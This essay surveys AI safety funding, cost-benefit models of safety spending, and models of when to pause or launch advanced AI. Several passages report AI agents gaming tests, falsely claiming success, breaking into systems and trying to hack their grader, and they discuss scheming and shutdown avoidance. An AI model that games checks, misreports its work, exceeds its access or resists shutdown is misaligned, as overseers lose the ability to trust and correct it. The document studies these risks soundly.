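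In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a snapshot of how it divides its computing power ("compute"). Safety work took about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. That figure covers only one week and relies on Anthropic's own classification of its work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. Six per cent of $4.1 billion is roughly $250 million, though the share may have been different that year and the sum excludes salaries.

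There is weak evidence that safety research has become a smaller share of what AI companies publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify companies' posts and papers based on their titles, and found a clear downward trend at Anthropic. This may only be because the company now publishes more about its other work.

Public programmes are much smaller. The main British one is the Alignment Project, run by the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The project started with just over £15 million in July 2025, according to the institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). OpenAI then added £5.6 million, and Microsoft and others also contributed. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the new total at over £27 million for some 60 projects, or about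 £450,000 each. The institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes a second programme, for protecting infrastructure and social systems from AI-related failures. It made 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each, for a total of at most £4 million.

These sums are small, but they matter to the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder of such work, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Alignment Project's £27 million is about three times that. An older British programme, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million. But American private investment in AI in 2025 was about eight thousand times the Alignment Project's funding.

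Philanthropic funding has grown since then. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $36 million to one group, Redwood Research. That is about as much as all 60 British projects received together. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in afterward.

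Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic has since done so, as the Associated Press reported in November 2026 in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Only part of the added philanthropic money would go to AI safety. As Stan points out, it would also make independent scrutiny of AI companies depend on those companies' value. A slowdown that lowered their share prices could then also shrink the budget for safety research.

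Company commitments are harder to add up. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). In May 2024 it disbanded the team that was to lead this work. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* reports that the chipmaker pledged an average of $50 million a year for five years, in computing capacity instead of grants.

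Some of the larger sums that companies announce for safety pay for things other than research. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes tools, training and technical help for organizations that run essential services. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports on the compute used to monitor models while they train and work. Both kinds of spending may prevent harm, but neither is meant to find out how to align a more capable model.

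In a May 2024 paper in *Science*, Bengio and colleagues proposed a much larger effort, calling on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They wanted the money to go to unsolved problems such as overseeing systems that can produce false but convincing output, understanding how models work inside, and testing whether a model would use a dangerous ability.

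No public evidence suggests that any large developer has come close to the target. If Anthropic's July week was typical, the company would have to raise safety's share of its research compute more than fivefold. Even OpenAI's 20% pledge, which came before the proposal, would have fallen short. A company could also approach the target by relabelling existing work, since the proposal's term "ethical use" might cover content filters and customer monitoring. Bengio and colleagues chose the fraction to make spending on safety comparable to spending on capabilities, and did not derive it from an estimate of what safety requires.

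### How much would be worth spending

The economist Charles Jones tried to work out a figure from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, models people who divide their income between consumption and efforts to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. The risk comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. If people spend a share *x* of their income on reducing it, the chance of extinction is

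*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀*e*^(−*αx*)

Here *δ*₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, which Jones sets at 1%. He sets *φ*, the fraction of that risk that spending could ever remove, at one half, so even unlimited spending leaves a risk of 0.5%. He assumes that spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, which makes *α*, the effectiveness of spending, about 6.9 over a ten-year period.

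He values a life at $10 million, roughly the figure US government agencies use to judge safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the $85,000 the American economy produces per person in a year. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

On these assumptions, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This removes two-thirds of the removable risk and lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. Spending this much for such a small reduction is worthwhile because the lives at stake are worth so much more.

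| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Remaining risk, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| Risk arrives after 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78 |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 |
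| Some weight on future people | 29.5 | 0.56 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. One per cent of American GDP is around $290 billion, about as much as private investors put into AI in the United States in 2025.

In a third of the runs, however, the best amount to spend was zero. This happens when the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. In the baseline, a small initial amount of spending produces benefits worth about three times its cost. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the benefits would be worth 60% of the cost, and it would be better to spend nothing. Nobody has measured how effective safety spending is, so Jones had to assume a value for the quantity that matters most. Shulman and Thornley's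 *Longtermism's Limited Role* also argues from standard cost-benefit analysis that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, and its case doesn't depend on caring about the distant future.

Jones takes the development of AI as given and asks only how much to spend on reducing the risk. He doesn't compare research with delay, so his result doesn't support research over a slowdown. The precedent he cites is closer to a slowdown. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%, mostly by curtailing economic activity. If delaying AI reduced the risk, the output lost through the delay could count as spending in Jones's sense.

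Time and money are also interchangeable in the model. The risk depends only on the total spent before the danger arrives, so spending 20% of GDP for five years reduces it as much as spending 10% for ten years. If that were true of safety research, a rich enough funder would never need a slowdown.

### Work that has to be done in order

More money speeds up some safety work. A company can test a model in ten thousand situations at the same time by using more machines. But researchers can't base a second experiment on the results of the first until the first has finished, and studying how a model behaves over a year of use takes at least a year. Other steps are slow because they depend on a few experienced people.

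Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, describes how much faster a job can get when only part of it can be sped up. If a fraction *p* of the job can go *k* times faster and the rest cannot, the whole job takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*k* of its former time. If more staff and machines could make 80% of a ten-year research programme a hundred times faster, the programme would still take just over two years, nearly all of it spent on the other 20%. Making the 80% a million times faster would still leave a programme of about two years.

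The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review became the bottleneck once AI wrote most of Anthropic's code. Safety research probably has more steps that need human review than programming does, since much of it is careful judgement about what a result means.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled the choice between more safety compute and more time. In the model, a company divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. At "full speed", capability research gets 50%, safety research 5% and customers 45%, and AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts in 18 months. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers all later danger. Extra safety compute can come from the customers' share, which leaves the pace of AI unchanged, or from capability research, which slows it.

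One result supports the argument for research. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, Gan finds that moving compute from customers to safety, with more moved early on, cuts the chance to 51%. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months. The best rule that Gan tested with the same loss to customers could also slow capability research, but it lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point. If the chance at full speed is 25%, moving the same compute lowers it to 14%.

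A company that followed this advice would still face a 50% chance of catastrophe in the first scenario. The percentages also come from assumed risks, and the model limits delays to 12 months, so it does not cover a longer slowdown. Gan also finds that slowing becomes the better choice if much of the progress in safety happens without dedicated compute, because extra time then helps much more than extra compute. The result therefore depends on how much of the work is sequential, which researchers have not measured well.

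### Whether safety research must wait for capable models

Some experiments are impossible until a capable enough model exists. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives this as his reason for rejecting a pause in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked companies to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world, or deceive and manipulate people to any significant degree. Amodei compares research on their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, but calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

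The argument is convenient for Amodei, because Anthropic sells frontier models and has gained a great deal from their progress since 2023, but it still has force. At Hugging Face, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded their performance. Researchers in 2023 could speculate about such behaviour, but they had no model in which they could observe it.

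Even so, the comparison with bacteria weakens Amodei's argument a little. Biologists first learned how cells switch genes on and off by studying bacteria, and much of what they learned helped them understand human cells. Part of alignment may be like psychology, which needs a subject with a mind, and part may be like genetics, which researchers can begin on something simpler. Russell and his colleagues worked out by reasoning alone why a capable system might avoid being switched off, years before anyone had such a system to test.

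Bengio and colleagues argue for an early start because the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation". In their view, using more computing power to train bigger models will not solve the main safety problems, some of which may need breakthroughs. The field also needs trained people, and a doctoral student who began work on alignment in 2023 would only now be finishing. Governments need years to write laws and hire experts, and a pause in 2023 could have given them more time, whether or not it helped with experiments.

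If Amodei is right about the experiments, the time for useful research runs from the first models worth studying to the first models too dangerous to build without the answers. Suppose the models worth studying arrive in year three and the dangerous ones in year six. A one-year pause in year one would delay both and still leave three years for the research, while the same pause in year four would delay only the dangerous models and leave four years. The claim that safety research needs capable models is therefore a reason to slow down once those models exist, rather than earlier. Amodei now accepts this, and believes that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

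The same claim is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on research alone. If research done too early achieves little, funders cannot make up for a short useful period by spending heavily before it. Researchers have to do the work within that period, and they can only go so fast because some steps must be done in order.

### Having AI do the research

Developers hope to get around that limit by having AI do much of the safety research. Copies of a model can work around the clock, and a company can run as many as its computers allow. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks this is essential because human alignment researchers are too few and too slow. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research and development already took about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in the same July week that safety work took 6%.

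*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how a full version of the plan might work. The paper comes from the AI Security Institute, which also funds alignment research. Researchers first check that a model is not "scheming", or secretly pursuing a hidden goal. They then use many copies of it to study how to align a slightly more capable successor. Together, the researchers and the models gather evidence and estimate the chance that the successor is scheming. If the chance is low enough, the successor joins the research, and the process repeats with a more capable model. As the models improve, the researchers hand over more of the work.

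Every step of automating safety research depends on someone being able to tell good research from bad. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is most optimistic about work that people can check by experiment or by formal methods, such as mathematical proof. If a model proposes a way to make another model more honest on a given test, anyone can run the test. Carlsmith proposes automating this kind of work first, doing a great deal of it, and then using the results to automate the rest safely.

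Bowkis and colleagues think that the most important safety work is research that is hard to check. A developer cannot test a very capable model by letting it do serious harm, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal about the real one. They have no known correct answers to check that judgement against, and people's intuitions about it may be systematically wrong. A model that learns from human approval will learn to produce research that looks right to its reviewers, and its remaining mistakes will be the ones they are least likely to catch.

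A second difficulty is that separate pieces of evidence may share the same flaw. Suppose that three tests each miss a scheming model one time in ten. If they fail for unrelated reasons, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. If a shared flaw makes them always fail together, all three will miss it one time in ten, a hundred times as often. Copies of one model have the same training and so tend to make the same mistakes. A thousand studies written by copies of one model could therefore provide much less evidence than a thousand studies by different people.

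Bowkis and colleagues also collect evidence of how models behaved in the first half of 2026. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, the model tried to cheat on the tests 45% of the time. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely reported having finished such a task in 29% of samples. Both companies have since released more capable models, and a task with no honest solution is an extreme case, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary research. But they show why a reviewer can't trust a model's report of success without checking it, particularly on hard problems.

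Human scientists also make mistakes, and whole fields have believed false theories for decades. Physicists long believed that an invisible "aether" carried light, until experiments corrected them. But developers who wrongly conclude that a very capable model is safe may find out only after they have deployed it. Bowkis and colleagues do not show that the plan will fail, and they discuss better ways to train and supervise research models. But the plan could fail even if every model involved is trying to help.

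AI also speeds up capability research, perhaps by more. A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* points out that developers can judge capability research by objective measures, such as revenue, and can try again after a failure, whereas alignment research depends on fallible human judgement and may allow no second attempt. Suppose AI can do 90% of capability research and 60% of safety research, in each case ten times as fast as people. By Amdahl's law, capability research as a whole would then go about 5.3 times as fast as before and safety research about 2.2 times, so safety research would fall further behind even though it had sped up.

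These fractions are invented, and the true ones could favour safety. A developer could also have its models do mostly safety research, but its capabilities would then advance more slowly, which is a slowdown even if the company describes it as a research budget.

### When the research is not finished in time

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) divides what people need to develop AI safely into three "security factors". Safety progress is the ability to build more capable systems safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be. Capability restraint is the ability to hold back development when safety requires it.

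Research can supply the first two but not the third. Suppose a company's researchers study its next model and correctly conclude that they don't know how to make it safe. Their risk evaluation has succeeded, but it protects nobody if the company trains the model anyway because a competitor would. As in the option-value example, the research helps only if the developers act on what it finds. Bengio and colleagues wrote that if safety remains too difficult, governments would need extreme measures to prevent developers from cutting corners.

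Carlsmith adds that the amount of time matters even if AI does all the alignment work. Carlsmith also argues that people who reject all restraint must either deny that humanity could ever need it to survive or accept that, if it did, "our plan is to die". This is harsh but mostly fair, though an opponent could reply that restraint would fail in practice or create its own dangers. Carlsmith takes both points seriously, and worries that an international regime could concentrate power or give ground to authoritarian states. Carlsmith mainly argues for having the option to slow down, which the essay calls "building the brakes", in case stronger evidence of danger appears.

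The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, doubts that Amodei's year or two of slowdown would be enough. Writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says that many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small. The group does not believe that researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system, even with help from AI, and it calls the companies' plans for such help "nebulous".

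Part of the disagreement is about how safe AI needs to be. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei writes of greatly reducing the risk, and cutting it from 20% to 5% would meet that standard. Lifland wants developers to know with high confidence that a system is safe before they build it, and a 5% risk would fall far short of that. The rest of the disagreement is about how much sequential work remains, which neither side can settle by pointing to a bigger budget. Lifland also notes that the American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown the group thinks necessary, so the United States probably could not slow down for that long without an international agreement.

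## How much delay is worth having

Amodei and the AI Futures Project could agree on how long safety research needs and still disagree about how much delay is worth having, because people lose something by waiting. At some point, another year of research reduces the risk too little to make up for that loss.

How much delay is worth having depends mostly on how fast research reduces the risk. Nobody has measured that rate, but two models from 2026 show how the best delay changes with it.

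### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people should launch a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, if only the interests of people now alive count. About 170,000 of those people already die each day. A superintelligence that did what its makers wanted might cure most of what kills people, including ageing. Bostrom compares launching it to heart surgery on a patient who may die during the operation but will soon die without it.

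He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. The average person has about 40 years left to live. He supposes that after a successful launch everyone would permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has probability *x* of killing everyone, it still raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%.

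That figure sounds absurd, partly because the choice is artificial, since people can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let *m*₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch, and *m*₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch. Let *p* be the chance that a launch would kill everyone. Suppose that safety research reduces *p* at a steady rate *g* from a starting value of *p*₀, so that after *t* years it is *p*₀*e*^(−*gt*). A *g* of 0.1 means that the risk falls by just under 10% a year.

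Waiting one more year does two good things. It raises the chance of a successful launch by about *gp*, and a successful launch is worth 1/*m*₁ years of life. People also get to live through the year itself. Against this, each person has a chance *m*₀ of dying during the year and missing the launch, which would have been worth (1 − *p*)/*m*₁ years on average. Waiting therefore pays as long as

*gp*/*m*₁ + 1 > *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁

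Multiplying both sides by *m*₁ and collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* > (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *g*)

So people should wait until the risk has fallen to the value on the right and then launch. With Bostrom's numbers, *m*₀ is 1/40 and *m*₁ is 1/1,400. If the risk starts at 50%, the rule gives these results:

| Rate at which risk falls (*g*) | Launch once the risk is below | Wait | Expected remaining life |
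| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 69% | None | 700 years |
| 0.1 | 19% | About 9.5 years | About 900 years |
| 1 | 2.4% | About 3 years | About 1,270 years |

In the first row, people should launch at once, even though the launch has a 50% chance of killing everyone. At that row's rate of research, waiting a year raises the chance of success by only half a percentage point. During that year, each person has a 2.5% chance of dying and so missing a launch that has a 50% chance of success, which is a loss of 1.25 points. If research is ten times as fast, the gain is 5 points a year and waiting is clearly better.

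Very fast research also shortens the wait, because there is soon little risk left to remove. At a *g* of 1, researchers remove most of it within three years. From a starting risk of 50%, the longest wait is about 9.6 years, when *g* is around 0.08. When *g* is below about 0.024, there is no wait.

In Bostrom's model, slow safety research is a reason to launch sooner unless the starting risk is higher than 50%, which is a problem for anyone who argues for a delay on the grounds that research is very slow. With a starting risk of 90%, even research as slow as *g* = 0.01 justifies a wait of about 26 years. If the risk is above 97% and research does not reduce it, people should never launch.

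### How firm the numbers are

The threshold depends little on the exact figure of 1,400 years, as long as the gain in lifespan is large. If a successful launch let people live for a million years, the threshold at a *g* of 0.1 would rise only from 19% to 20%, because *m*₁ is already tiny compared with *m*₀. But if the launch added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be under 7% and the wait about 20 years.

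The assumed death rate matters more, and it probably makes waiting look worse than it is. If 2.5% of the world's 8.3 billion people died each year, there would be over 200 million deaths, more than three times the actual number. The average person has about 40 years left, but the model spreads deaths evenly over time, when most of them will come decades from now. At today's actual rate of about 0.75%, the threshold falls from 19% to about 6% at a *g* of 0.1, and from 69% to about 39% at a *g* of 0.01. A 50% risk would then be too high for an immediate launch. The thresholds would rise slowly as today's population aged, but the waits would still be longer than in the table.

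Bostrom also considers people who care less about later years than about the next few. If they discount the future at 3% a year, the centuries of extra life lose most of their weight, and *m*₀ + *g* in the rule becomes *m*₀ + *g* + 0.03. At a *g* of 0.01, the best wait then rises from zero to 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, it falls back to zero. At a *g* of 0.1, the same two changes move the wait from 9.5 years to 11.6 and then to 6.7. The best wait is therefore much more sensitive to these assumptions when research is less productive.

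A medical advance could also lengthen the wait. If it cut the death rate by 90% without superintelligence, the wait at a *g* of 0.1 would grow from 9.5 years to about 34. Bostrom agrees that such an advance could postpone the best date considerably, but he gives no probability for it.

Even if people agreed on the numbers, they would disagree about how long to wait. The old and the sick have the most to lose by waiting, whereas a healthy 20-year-old has less to lose by giving researchers another decade. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best delay shorter.

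### Moving fast and pausing late

So far *g* has been constant. In a more elaborate version, Bostrom assumes that safety research is moderately productive until a system capable of superintelligence exists, and then suddenly much more productive, because researchers could study the system itself and use its abilities in their work. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that, because researchers would have solved the easier problems.

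Suppose that the risk is 50% when such a system is ready, and that it falls at a rate of 1 per year for the first year and 0.02 per year afterwards. After one year the risk is 18%. Research is then so slow that further delay is worthwhile only if the risk is above 54%, so the best pause is exactly one year. If the risk had kept falling at the faster rate, the best pause would have been three years, and the remaining risk would have been 2.4%.

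Bostrom advises developing the system quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it widely, an approach he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In some of his scenarios, even speeding up development is worthwhile, to reach the productive period sooner. This agrees with Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have come too early to be useful.

He also adds safety tests, each of which the system fails with a probability equal to the true risk. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to go on working if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a launch date in advance. As with option value, this only helps if the people in charge base their decision on the results.

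A late pause is hard to plan because someone has to recognize the right moment for it. In *Import AI 445*, a newsletter by an Anthropic employee, Clark thinks critics might compare the plan to catching a falling knife, where you get hurt if you grab too early and miss if you grab too late. The pressure to go ahead would also be strongest at that moment, because the system would be finished and very valuable.

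Another weakness is that in Bostrom's main models all the danger from AI comes at launch, so a finished system is harmless until someone deploys it. This is doubtful, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. He does allow that near-complete systems could make the world more dangerous, for instance by spreading the ability to make biological weapons, and treats this as a reason to keep the pause short.

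Bostrom does not present any of this as a policy. He lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. For example, a pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later, and a short one may become a permanent ban. He also notes that even a failed campaign for a pause might increase funding for safety research, because politicians would find funding easier to accept than a pause.

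### Counting future generations

Bostrom's paper leaves out the people who would never be born if everyone died, and much of its result depends on this omission. He notes that the risk in his models can also stand for the expected share of people who die. In that case, a 19% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 19% of the population. Most people would consider the first much worse, because humanity could recover from the second.

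A 2021 post by Damon Binder, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, gives a timing rule for humanity as a whole. As Bostrom summarizes it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background hazard rate. That rate is the yearly chance that something other than the launch, such as a nuclear war, destroys humanity, given that humanity has survived so far.

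The algebra is almost the same as before, with the background hazard, *h*, in place of the individual death rate. Waiting a year raises the chance of a safe launch by *gp* through lower risk and lowers it by *h*(1 − *p*) through the background hazard, so people should launch when the risk has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *g*). Humanity does not age as individuals do, so its background hazard is presumably far below 2.5% a year. The table is based on an assumed hazard of 0.1% a year and again starts from a 50% risk.

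| Rate at which risk falls (*g*) | Wait, counting only people now alive | Wait, for humanity's survival | Risk at launch, for humanity's survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | None | About 170 years | 9.1% |
| 0.1 | About 9.5 years | About 39 years | 1.0% |
| 1 | About 3 years | About 6 years | 0.1% |

Concern for people now alive and concern for humanity's survival lead to the most different launch dates when research is slow. At a *g* of 0.01, the first favors an immediate launch, while the second favors a wait longer than anyone now alive would live. If research is fast, the two dates are only three years apart. Productive safety research would therefore ease the conflict between the living and later generations as well as reduce the risk.

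The long waits depend on a low background hazard. If that hazard were 1% a year instead of 0.1%, the threshold at a *g* of 0.01 would be 50%, and there would again be no reason to wait. People who agree about AI and future generations may still disagree about delay because they differ on how likely nuclear war and engineered pandemics are.

Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!* is the harshest published criticism of Bostrom's paper. Haggstrom regards Bostrom's earlier work as part of the foundation of longtermism, the view that the distant future matters a great deal, and was shocked to see him count only the living. Bostrom openly states this restriction and leaves the other perspective for later. Haggstrom replies that a researcher is responsible for choosing which half of the analysis to publish first, since a misaligned superintelligence may arrive in the meantime and leave no chance to publish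 the other. Politicians or company heads could easily remember the surgery comparison and forget that the paper counts only the living.

Haggstrom also objects that the calculation replaces what people want with what would lengthen and improve their lives. If asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, most people would probably dismiss the question rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Bostrom considers people's concern for each other but thinks its effects roughly cancel out, because grandparents want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren want an earlier one for their grandparents'. But this covers only people alive now, and many people also care what happens after everyone they know is dead.

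Haggstrom thinks the launch should have the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent. A dying patient might answer that nobody has asked for consent to the delay either. But nobody can undo a launch that kills everyone, whereas a majority that regrets a delay can end it, though too late for some people.

### Risk that comes with time and risk that comes with progress

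Binder's rule compares two kinds of danger that Bostrom distinguished in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State risk comes from being in a vulnerable condition, and it builds up for as long as the condition lasts. Step risk, which some writers call transition risk, comes from a particular event. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses asteroid strikes as an example of state risk and the creation of the first superintelligence as an example of step risk. Delaying superintelligence does not by itself make that step safer, but it leaves humanity exposed to asteroids and other state risks for longer.

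Economists have used this distinction to argue that faster progress may be safer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) criticizes earlier work for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe. If a dangerous technology already exists, standing still means living with it indefinitely. Growth can reduce the danger by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making people richer, and so more willing to pay for safety. The paper finds that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may be high. An earlier version (2024) adds that faster progress means less time at each level of technology.

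Suppose that a society has ten technological steps ahead of it. Each step carries a hazard of 1% (the step risk), and each year between steps carries a hazard of 0.2% (the state risk). At one step every ten years, the steps contribute 0.1 and the hundred years contribute 0.2, for a total hazard of 0.3, or a 26% chance of catastrophe. At one step every five years, the steps still contribute 0.1, but the fifty years contribute only 0.1, and the chance falls to 18%.

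The last part of that result depends on an assumption. In a passage from their paper in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that bringing dangerous experiments forward leaves their total risk unchanged unless the hazard rises more than proportionally with the speed of experimentation. Rushed testing could easily have that effect. If doubling the speed doubles the hazard of each step, the faster path in the example adds 0.2 from the steps and 0.1 from the years, which is no better than the slower path. The safest speed is then between the two, at about one step every seven years.

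Their argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks standing still is safe. It is weaker as a case for speeding up AI in particular, because it concerns technological growth in general. A society could develop vaccines quickly and AI slowly, and lower both kinds of risk. How much a slower pace reduces the risk of the AI step also depends on what safety researchers accomplish in the extra time, which is the subject of Li Gan's model.

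### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds on Gan's earlier model of a company that divides its compute between customers, capability research and safety research. Development at full speed takes 18 months, as in the earlier model, and the company's total compute doubles every six months.

State hazard comes from operating the current model, and builds up every month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger one, and depends on how far capability advances, however quickly. Safety knowledge reduces both:

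monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × *e*^(−*S*)

Here *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which protects later models as well as the current one. At the usual 5% share of compute, a month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, so halving that hazard takes about eight months. Extra compute has diminishing returns, so if the company puts all its compute into safety, 20 times the usual share, researchers learn only 2.74 times as fast, and halving the hazard takes 2.9 months.

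At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, when the models are strongest and improving fastest.

Suppose a regulator promises that the monthly hazard across three leading companies will never exceed about 5%, and that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late, because by then a foreign rival could catch up. Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would create 57 times the permitted hazard. The company therefore has to halve the hazard almost six times, which takes at least 17.2 months even if it puts all its compute into safety research. It has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted 12, so at this level of productivity it has enough time.

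If safety research is less productive than Gan assumes, the 17.2-month delay grows. At 0.57 of the assumed productivity, it reaches 30 months. Below that, no policy can keep both the danger and the delay within the promised limits, so the regulator has to allow more of one or the other. A better timetable would not help, because researchers cannot produce the necessary knowledge any faster.

Gan also describes a plan that works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. The company spends the first year using all its compute for safety research, then develops its models on the original schedule, one year late. Its total compute has quadrupled by then, so development takes an eighth of it at each stage instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research. For productivity between 0.57 and 0.69 of the assumed value, Gan neither gives a plan that works nor shows that none exists.

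At a productivity of 0.69, the plan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose only 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years, but they receive nothing for the first 30 months. The five-year loss is small only because compute grows so fast that most of the value comes in the later years. A company with investors and rivals would find such a plan very hard to accept, and Gan's model does not consider whether the company would comply.

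Evidence that research is more productive greatly reduces the delay and lost services needed to keep the promises. If the regulator can rule out anything below the assumed productivity, the company needs to study safety for only 7.5 months before it resumes development, and customers lose 4.1% of five-year services instead of 13%. The remaining risk is again about 8%, because the plan uses the higher productivity to save time and services rather than to push risk further below the ceiling.

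### What people do with the delay

Gan compares two ways a company could pause capability research for 12 months, each starting at its best date. In one, the freed compute goes to safety research, and in the other, all compute, including the usual safety share, goes to customers.

| Use of compute during the pause | Speed of learning, compared with usual | Time to halve later danger | Chance of catastrophe (75% at full speed) |
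| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freed compute goes to safety | 2.16 times | About 4 months | 20% |
| All compute goes to customers | 0.5 times | About 16 months | 63% |

Some learning continues in the second case, because Gan assumes that companies learn something about safety just by watching their models in use. Both pauses delay development equally, but the one with research lowers the risk more than four times as much. In this model, most of the benefit of a pause comes from the research done during it. But a company earns more during a pause by serving customers, and a rule that only forbids training stronger models would let it choose between the two.

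Slowing down can raise the risk of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing. Gan models a rule that permanently reduces capability research to 7.7% of compute, so that development takes 30 months instead of 18. If the company learns nothing about safety, it takes just as many dangerous steps and spends longer operating each dangerous model, and the chance of catastrophe rises by about 5 percentage points. This result applies Trammell and Aschenbrenner's point about state risk to AI itself.

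One exception is a 12-month pause at the very start, which lowers the chance by almost 5 points even if nobody learns anything. The first model is not very dangerous to keep running, and compute keeps growing during the pause, so the company later moves faster through the stages where the models are most dangerous. This result assumes that moving faster doesn't make each step riskier. If it does, the sudden catch-up could cancel the benefit.

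A strict ceiling on monthly hazard can also increase the total risk when research is unproductive. If research were a quarter as productive as assumed, keeping the hazard under the ceiling would delay development by 52 months. In a comparison that holds the full-speed risk at 75%, the low hazard over those months would add up to a total risk 20 percentage points higher than at full speed.

Gan and Bostrom differ on when to pause. In Gan's main scenario, the best time to pause is at the very beginning, when the current model is fairly safe and nearly all the danger is still ahead. Pausing for 12 months then, using the freed compute for safety research, and returning to the original schedule afterwards cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. By about month 16 of 18, waiting another month does more harm than good, because the model is already very dangerous to operate and little of the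 remaining danger can be avoided.

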